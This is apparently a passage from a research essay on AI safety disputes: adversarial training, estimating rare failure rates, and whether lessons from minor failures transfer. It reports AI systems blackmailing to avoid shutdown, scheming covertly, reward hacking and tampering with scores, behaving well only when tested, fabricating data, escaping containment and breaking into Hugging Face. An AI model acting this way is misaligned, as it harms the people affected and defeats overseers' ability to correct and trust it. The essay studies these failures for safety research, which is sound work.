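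### Measurements that tell the outcomes apart

Several of these experiments contain a test that distinguishes the possible outcomes.

| Test after training | If the failure is gone | If it has moved | If the system conceals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the old failures | None work | None work | None work |
| Train a new attacker against the repaired system | Finds little, however much it spends | Finds related failures cheaply | Finds little if the system recognises the search |
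| Alter the system's activations | Behaviour stays absent | Behaviour may return | Behaviour may return |
| Retrain on a few bad examples | System relearns slowly, like one that never had the behaviour | Relearns quickly | Relearns quickly |
| Use a hidden trigger known only to the experimenters | Nothing happens | Behaviour appears if the trigger was not covered | Behaviour appears |

No single test is enough. When an attacker finds no failures, the system may be safe or its failures may be hidden, and retraining can help distinguish these cases. Retraining is better at detecting leftover knowledge than bad intentions, because a model can retain dangerous knowledge without intending to misuse it. Altering activations can make even a harmless model misbehave. The hidden-trigger test is the only one whose results experimenters can check directly, but it works only for failures they planted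 themselves.

### Whether robustness grows or stalls

The disagreement over effort is about how the time needed to find a failure changes as training continues. Redwood's contractors initially took 13 minutes per failure. If each campaign of training doubles that time, it will exceed a working year of 2,000 hours after 14 campaigns. If each campaign instead adds 13 minutes, reaching 2,000 hours will take more than 9,000 campaigns. Redwood measured only one doubling, which fits both patterns.

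In the Go results, robustness seems to have stalled, at least when the program has little time to search. After nine rounds of defence, the new attacker passed a 60% win rate sooner than the original attacker had against an undefended program. With deeper search, the defended program was harder to beat than the original. Anthropic's figures suggest that robustness grew, but the researchers changed the test questions, the rewards and the protected model between versions, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

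A convincing experiment would run many more rounds of adversarial training and have a separate team attack the system after each one. That team should contribute nothing to the training data, be free to invent new methods, and report how much computation it used per failure found, alongside the defender's total. Go is a good place to start because computers can score every game. If the attacker's computation rose from the present 5–26% of the defender's to well over 100% and kept rising, that would be strong evidence that robustness grows with effort. If it stayed at 5–26% after dozens of rounds, and attackers still found versions of the same weakness, it would be hard to dispute that progress had stalled.

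For language models, the experiment would also need to check whether training hides failures instead of removing them. Another team could plant several hidden failures before training begins and tell neither the defenders nor the attackers what triggers them. After each round, it would test whether the triggers still work. If the attackers need more effort to find failures but the planted ones survive, training is making failures harder to find without making the model safer.

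## The disagreement over whether the chance of an unseen failure can be estimated

An attacker who breaks a system shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use. Anyone deciding whether to release the system needs to know that rate, and by the rule of three, a failure-free test puts only a weak limit on it. The Alignment Research Center hopes to calculate such rates from a network's structure, layer by layer. Other researchers estimate them from samples, and some of these estimates have proved accurate for failures thousands of times too rare for ordinary testing to find. Researchers disagree about how far that success extends to failures that matter.

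### Counting failures in a simulated release

The simplest approach is to make ordinary testing as large and realistic as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with real ChatGPT conversations from an older model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, then check the forecast by grading real traffic in the same way.

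When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the results. On average, these were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, largely because many barely changed. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The true rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real product, which engineers can probably fix.

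Sample size is harder to fix. To look for new kinds of misbehaviour, the team audited about 700,000 replies and assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour found in 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000, would appear about 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can miss rarer behaviours.

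### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, gets around the shortage of failures by producing them on purpose and then correcting for having done so. For a language model, it works like this:

1. Make an altered version of the model that fails much more often.
2. Collect answers from the altered version and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
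3. Give each harmful answer a weight, which is the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the altered version would.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request 10 times in 100,000 attempts, twice bluntly and eight times wrapped in a story. A thousand ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 90% of the time. Now suppose the altered version answers bluntly 10% of the time and with a story 40% of the time. Each harmful answer is weighted by its original probability divided by its new one, which gives 0.00002/0.1, or 0.0002, for a blunt answer and 0.00008/0.4, also 0.0002, for a story. A thousand samples from the altered version would contain about 500 harmful answers with a total weight of about 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001,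 the original model's rate of harmful answers.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used the method on 313 harmful requests and five safety-trained language models. They first showed why a single answer per request is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but to 74.0% at least once when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

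To build the altered version, they calculated the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added it to the model's activations while it wrote. They could also have the altered version write only the opening of an answer and the original write the rest, or blend the two models' probabilities, which keeps the weights from growing too large. An automatic search picked the settings. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

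The brute-force estimates came from 10,000 answers per request, too few to confirm probabilities much below one in 10,000. A single harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with true probabilities from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. For one request, Angell and colleagues put the Phi-4 model's chance of a harmful answer at five in a trillion, and one of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling could check the second figure, but nobody has checked the first. Because rewording can change the probability this much, an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what users will get when they ask in their own words.

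### How importance sampling goes wrong

The altered version has to fail in the same ways as the original, in roughly the same proportions. Suppose it answers bluntly half the time and tells a story only once in a million answers. A blunt answer now has a weight of 0.00004, so a run of a thousand samples with no story gives an estimate of 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. A story has a weight of 80, so the one run in a thousand that contains a story gives an estimate of 8%. The estimates still average to the true value over many runs, but nearly every run is too low, and the error doesn't show in the samples because all the observed weights are equal.

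Longer answers make the problem worse, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for each of its tokens. If the two models differ by 10% in the same direction on each of 100 tokens, the weight is off by a factor of almost 14,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered version to avoid this. Training rewards a signal that rises as the failure becomes more likely, and penalises the altered version for departing from the original. The penalty gets stronger when the observed weights become too uneven. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, this one needs only the signal, not examples of the failure. For an agent that gains special permissions and then deletes a database, the signal could be the probability of the delete command.

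They tested the method on more than 300 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In most tests, the event was a chosen token appearing somewhere in the output. This event is harmless, but its true probability is easy to check because the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each step. Adding up the chosen token's probability at each step until it appears, then averaging over many runs, gives the event's true probability even if the token never appears in any of them.

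For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is included. With only 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, about 95% of estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That would be imprecise for a common event, but it is enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion one. Yang and colleagues warn that evenly distributed weights do not prove that the altered version covers every way the event can happen. If the signal misses one of them, the penalty cannot recover it.

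### Approaching a rare event in stages

Researchers can also estimate the chance of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for answers that repeat endlessly. They only needed to send prompts and read the answers, so they could test commercial models.

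With Claude Sonnet 4.6 set to high reasoning effort, the researchers began with 1,000 prompts, each a string of 40 tokens chosen from another model's vocabulary using a list of random numbers. The longest tenth of the answers exceeded 878 tokens. The researchers made small random changes to the prompts behind those answers and kept only the changes that still produced more than 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the new answers exceeded 1,719 tokens, and the next cut-off was 8,118. In the final set, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 gives a probability of about one in 3,000 that an answer reaches that length. This took 3,700 answers, whereas plain sampling would need about 300,000 to measure such a probability to within 10%.

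Eshra and colleagues also used brute-force sampling in four set-ups, where the two methods agreed, and they claim accuracy only over the range those tests covered. They stress that the estimates are not deployment rates. Changing the model that supplied the prompts sometimes changed the estimate a hundredfold. The approach suits answer length because a long answer is a step towards a very long one, but a system that behaves perfectly until some condition holds has no such intermediate steps.

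*SCARCE* applies the same idea to jailbreaks, using a safety model's internal states to score how close a conversation is to known failures. Where at least one user in a thousand was an attacker, its estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, though the reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way. The method corrects for jailbreaks that its score overlooks by measuring how many it overlooks on labelled examples. If attackers invent a kind of jailbreak missing from those examples, the estimate will be too low.

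### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test with no failures to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. They give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces it once in a million tries is a greater risk than one that produces it once in a trillion, even if neither does so during the test.

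Extreme value theory suggests that if p is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, −log(−log p) should rise in a straight line with log n. When p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in n should then shrink the exponent by the same proportion, so p rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

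Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in a thousand has 10^−4. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the probability is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million. A developer could therefore see no failures in a thousand queries and still infer that a much larger release would probably include a query that elicits the failure fairly often.

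Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. They usually measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, because measuring every useful answer would have taken far more resources. They never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and they drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They still think the method could extend to billions of queries, because that is only slightly further on a logarithmic scale.

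Schwarzer and Niekum give reasons to doubt the forecast. They tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, to predict how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was about 60 times too low.

Part of the error is random, and part arises because the true curve bends. The most dangerous part comes from kinds of input that the test happens to lack. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

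Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. It also reduced the risk, but only because a safeguard blocks changes that would increase the risk. In a run without the safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training helps only with kinds of input that developers can already sample.

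Schwarzer and Niekum favour extrapolation partly because importance sampling requires testers to deliberately cause many severe failures. This is acceptable when the failure is text produced in a laboratory, but much less so when the system being tested is an agent with working tools.

### Which mistakes cost more

Underestimating the chance of a catastrophe is far worse than overestimating it. Researchers often score estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where q is the true probability and p the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and some methods often return zero because they never find a failure. Earlier researchers got around this by using the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates, but nobody has those probabilities in practice.

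Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The best method depended on that choice in tests on transformers of one, two and four layers, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their staged search through the model's activations usually did best when both kinds of error were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the Alignment Research Center's older method of recombining pieces of activations could do best, because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer that method, although estimates that are always too high would also hold back safe systems.

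The depth of the checks varies a great deal between methods.

| Method | What testers need | Rarest probability checked |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated release (Williams and colleagues) | Past conversations and graders | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Altered activations (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights and a judge | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Altered weights (Yang and colleagues) | The model's weights and a signal to train on | About 1 in 1 billion, for harmless tokens |
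| Staged search of prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Only prompts and answers | Around 1 in 10,000 at best, for very long or repetitive answers |
| Staged search of activations (Parulekar and Liu) | The model's activations | About 1 in 1 billion, for harmless tokens |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | An elicitation probability for each query | Mostly the worst of up to 90,000 queries |

Researchers have verified estimates near one in a billion only for events that a computer can define exactly. When a judge has to recognise harm, they have verified estimates only down to about one in 100,000.

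### What the estimates take for granted

The accuracy of any estimate is limited by the judge that decides which answers are harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and the real failure rate is one in a billion. Even a perfect sampling method would then give an estimate of about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times too high. If the judge cannot recognise some kind of harm, the method will estimate the probability of that harm as zero, however many samples it uses. The deception graders used by Williams and colleagues often rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would become less reliable if models learned to hide their intentions there.

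A system that chooses when to fail creates a different problem. Sampling methods have one advantage against it, because researchers can compute the probability of any answer to a given prompt directly from the network, and the system can disguise that probability only by recognising the prompt as a test. If a deceptively aligned system misbehaved at random, as Ziegler imagined, importance sampling might well expose it. But if it waits for a sign that no test prompt contains, its chance of misbehaving on every test prompt may be practically zero, and an estimate based on those prompts would be useless for predicting its behaviour in deployment.

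Its failures would also cluster in time, unlike random ones. If a thousand failures occur at random, the first few come early, and developers have some chance to respond. But if they all depend on one condition, such as a date, there may be none for a year and then a thousand in a day.

Realistic prompts reduce this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Agents are harder to fool because they can inspect files and networks. The team used a second model to imitate the results of tool calls in OpenAI's internal coding sessions. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, its imitations passed as real 49.5% of the time in paired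 comparisons, where 50% would mean that the checker could not tell them apart. The checker was based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable system might notice the difference. The conversations also came from users of older models, and may lack the opportunities that a new model's abilities create.

### What a convincing validation would look like

Developers could start with failures that a program can count, such as answers longer than 20,000 tokens. They would forecast the failure rate from a few thousand test conversations, publish the forecast, release the model, and count the actual failures. Measuring a rate of one in 10 million to within 10% takes about a billion conversations, and deployed models handle billions of queries a day. This would test extrapolation over five or six orders of magnitude instead of three, on real users and without a judge.

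For failures that need a judge, one team could build models with planted faults and control how often the trigger appears, so that it knows each fault's true rate. A second team would receive the models and ordinary samples of the inputs, but not the triggers, and would estimate each rate and an upper limit on it. Some faults should occur at random, and others only under a condition that is absent from the samples. The teams should agree beforehand how heavily to penalize underestimates, and report how often the true rate exceeded the stated limit.

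If the methods succeeded on the random faults, that would justify using their estimates to limit accidental errors, such as a chatbot's occasional harmful answer. Success on the conditional faults would be much more surprising, and would remove the strongest reason for doubting estimates of catastrophic risk. If the methods passed only the first test, a low estimate would still provide no information about the risk from a system that was waiting for an opportunity to cause harm.

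## The disagreement over whether survivable failures predict fatal ones

If a system waits for an opportunity to misbehave, testers can't measure how often it will. People who hope to learn from smaller failures therefore have to argue indirectly, from mistakes that developers have already found and corrected. Yudkowsky expects those lessons to fall far short, while Christiano and later optimists expect much more to carry over.

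Neither side can run the decisive experiment, because it would need a system that could really take over. Researchers can test the weaker claim that correcting one kind of misbehaviour also reduces misbehaviour in situations that look quite different. If lessons often fail to transfer even between harmless tests, the optimists' case is weaker. If they usually transfer, the remaining dispute is over how much a real chance at power would differ from those tests. Transformer quotes Garriga-Alonso, who thinks no new model will gain a decisive advantage because models cost so much to build and improve fairly slowly during training. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects problems especially when AI systems become more powerful than humans, since they will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they do.

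### Teaching a model not to blackmail

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to stop Anthropic's models from blackmailing fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown, and checked whether each one also worked in other situations.

They first considered whether training had rewarded the behaviour by accident, or whether training for other skills had caused it as a side effect. They concluded that it came mainly from a gap in safety training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety data consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When the model later had to act with tools, it seems to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters do in human writing. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, it misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

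The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. The researchers generated scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to act unethically. They then measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on three tests covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
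|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the right decision | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the right decision and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The 15% is surprising because every example showed the right choice in nearly the right situation. To get the ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as being open about its uncertainty and respecting established rules, then removed them before training. This improved the explanations without changing the decisions.

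In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant, which faces no temptation itself, helps the user think it through. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, beating even the model trained on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests.

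Anthropic had already found the same thing with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on scenarios like the tests cut the model's blackmail rate almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues regard training on the test as risky because it hides a problem while leaving most of it in place.

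Optimists can point out that advice given in a chat changed what a model did in a different situation, when it acted alone with tools. Documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though neither was about blackmail. In smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

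Pessimists can point out that the most natural remedy produced a model that earned an excellent score but still misbehaved elsewhere. The researchers found this out because they had other tests that didn't resemble the training. Developers trying to prevent a takeover can audit for lesser misbehaviour, but they can't check the result against a takeover. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action, and that they don't know whether the methods will keep working in more capable models.

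### Traits that nobody rewarded

Training can also spread bad habits, including ones that earn no reward themselves. In a toy experiment by Soubki and colleagues, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but good actions tended to come with an unrelated trait. Training made the trait more common. When the researchers made the trait more common among bad actions instead, training made it rarer.

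*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick that works in one environment out of a hundred is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader wants is reinforced in all of them. The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start.

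This complicates Kutasov and colleagues' advice to make safety training more varied. They found that adding tools to chat environments improved behaviour in the blackmail tests, even though the model never needed the tools. Variety seems to reinforce whatever strategy earns reward in every environment. That strategy may be good conduct if the graders reward it consistently, or pleasing the graders if they have flaws. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

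Hacks can also spread. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments with loopholes, where language models learned to appear safe only when a situation looked like a test, to overstate their confidence in their answers, and to tamper with a score field they could reach. Sometimes the ordinary performance score held steady or rose while the models exploited the loophole more often. Some of these shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. So transfer is not always good, because a survivable failure can predict a worse one by helping to cause it.

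Training cannot directly reward or penalize a betrayal that never happens in training, but the disposition to betray could still spread by accompanying another trait that earns reward. The theory implies this, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Automated researchers and failures with a score

Correction is fastest when a computer can score the result. The best example is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to reduce ten known failures in small language models and took several precautions to make sure the gains were real.

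For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks at once. The new method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, so closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another gives 60%, but 90% and 0% gives 0%. A method also had to preserve the model's general abilities, and the agents never saw any benchmark's test questions.

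The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 82% for deception, but only 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. The results did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. This fits the blackmail experiments, where training that closely matched one test gave a misleading score.

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the optimists' plan, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some of its alignment training, but not most of it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training of the released model.

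The result is impressive for so little data, but the two models were almost equally capable, and the score covered only the same ten failures. The researchers did not test whether the gains from any of their methods would persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues limit their claim to problems with objective measurements, partly because human judges might miss an automated researcher's errors on other problems. Some dangerous failures also have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may show up only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training used in their study. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

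The researchers also know that their agents were not trying very hard to cheat. In 26 of the 39 runs with confirmed cheating, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer, and none of those runs reached the top three. An agent that cared more about its score could be much harder to catch. The experiment therefore strongly supports iteration where people can count failures, but it gives little information about the failures that pessimists fear.

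### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to read a set of safety principles and reason about them before acting. According to *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), this cut covert actions, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, by a factor of about 30 in some models, though it did not eliminate them. This is a reason for optimism because the researchers provoked the problem in controlled tests, tried a remedy and measured a large improvement.

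As with Anthropic's audits, though, some of the improvement may come from models recognising the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model acts covertly in 6% of tests before training and 0.2% afterwards. The model could have become 30 times more honest. But suppose training only taught it to recognise 97% of tests and behave well in them. It would still act covertly in 6% of the remaining 3%, which is 0.18% of all tests. The results would show nearly the same improvement, although the model would be no more honest in real use. The size of the fall alone can't show which of these happened, or whether the truth lies somewhere in between.

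Developers can learn more by checking whether better test results lead to better behaviour in use. OpenAI did this after incidents led it to pause internal use of a new model for long-running tasks. It built adversarial tests from the failures it had seen, improved the model's training, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of judging each action separately. It found that better test results led to safer behaviour in deployment.

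This is some of the best evidence that developers can learn useful lessons from survivable failures, because it doesn't rest on tests alone. But the company could see these failures and could shut the model off. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi wrote that iteration could work if developers used it to find the underlying problem, but that they were "sitting on a time bomb" if they kept patching the marginal case.

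### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI

Optimists also argue that people will notice early failures and act on them, a claim that misbehaviour outside the laboratory puts to the test. The most serious case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained internet access, exploited security flaws and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models and datasets. The agents accessed limited private data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

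Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI also acknowledged, in a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways.

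In September, OpenAI published six more cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that one model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, tried disposable email accounts, and then made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. Another model wrote instructions into its own summaries, including directions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Models also used an internal software repository to pass answers between training tasks that were supposed to be separate.

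| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 and January 2026 | Models uploaded task data to public file-hosting services without asking the user | Published the cases in September 2026 |
| 27 June 2026 | A tool flagged agents moving through the network | Let the evaluation continue |
| July 2026 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Began working with Hugging Face and disclosed the breach the next day |
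| 20 September 2026 | A research model escaped from a restricted training environment | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |

The September escape was the most worrying repeat. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure the company's research environments in response to the July breach. Thirty-three days later, a model escaped through a gap in the filter that limits which internet addresses a system can look up. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed.

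OpenAI's later response was stronger. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

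These measures show that OpenAI learned from its failures, but mostly about containment. A model without internet access can't break into another company's systems, whatever it is trying to do, and this may be the most valuable lesson available. But it gives little evidence of what the model would do with access. Under the optimists' argument, developers will eventually have to rely on a future system's behaviour, because they will want it to do useful work in the outside world.

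The Hugging Face breach also weakens the argument that companies can correct a product between one release and the next, because the dangerous model was a prototype that users would never have seen. Tests just before release come too late for a system that can do harm during training or evaluation.

Optimists can reasonably reply that the process worked in an important sense. Agents misused the internet in small ways for months before the breach, which did limited damage and led to much stricter controls. Fried and Sabin also report that many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, an alignment research lead at OpenAI, blamed both weaknesses inside the company and capabilities that had grown faster than it expected. If the experts are right, the incidents are better evidence of carelessness than of how alignment generalises.

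But carelessness is part of the dispute. Iteration protects people only if someone interprets the warning correctly and acts in time, and in June a person looked at the right alert and made the wrong call. OpenAI itself sees a limit on what it can carry forward from one level of capability to the next. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star". One reason it gives is that complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

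In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs, and coached whistleblowers. Blackmail, the best-known failure, had largely disappeared from Anthropic's own tests by then, so a low score on it was a poor guide to what models in general might do next.

### Findings that would move each side

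Chen and colleagues suggest an almost direct test of the dispute. They want to train a forecaster on a model's training set-up, capabilities and earlier failures, and have it predict rare or new failures in the next generation. A developer could publish the predictions before training each new model, and an outside team that hadn't seen them could look for serious failures. If the forecasts caught nine in ten of these failures over several generations, including failures that had no benchmark, pessimists would have to accept that weaker systems provide a lot of information about stronger ones. If the forecasts caught three in ten and missed the worst ones, optimists could no longer assume that the next problem will resemble the last.

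The result would need careful interpretation, because an outside team can count only the failures it finds. A forecaster might correctly predict every failure the team found and still miss one that every model in the series was hiding.

The blackmail experiments suggest a second test. One team could build models with a planted aim that leads to sabotage only when the model has strong evidence that nobody can undo it. Another team, knowing nothing about the aim, would teach the models ethical reasoning and advice as Kutasov and colleagues did. If the sabotage disappeared, even in environments that the models took to be real, that would be much better evidence of deep generalisation than a low rate of blackmail. If the sabotage survived while every ordinary audit improved, that would be evidence against the optimists' view. As with planted trigger phrases, the aim might be unusually easy to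 remove, so removing it would be weaker evidence for the optimists than its survival would be against them.

OpenAI's incident reports could provide evidence from real use if the company keeps publishing them. It has promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. More complicated cases, especially those involving other organisations, will take longer. Outsiders could use the dates to check whether each kind of failure stops after the company responds. If models kept escaping through new gaps in containment after several rounds of repairs, that would count against the view that developers correct underlying problems. A long run without repeats would support that view, provided models became more capable and kept a similar amount of freedom. Fewer escapes from offline training would not be enough, because training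 offline makes escapes less likely whatever the model's aims.

Pessimists could still discount all of this evidence because none of the systems tested would be able to take over. That objection is legitimate, but it is harder to sustain without an account of what changes once a system can. In one such account, Greenblatt expects "lots of stuff" to start breaking down once models are far beyond human ability, because people would no longer understand the work they are checking. Researchers could study part of this problem now by limiting overseers' knowledge or time and measuring whether corrections still transfer as the gap between overseers and models widens. If transfer declined gradually, developers would have some warning of where their methods stop working. But if it held up until overseers fell a certain distance behind and then collapsed, a record of successful corrections would be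 weak evidence about the next system.
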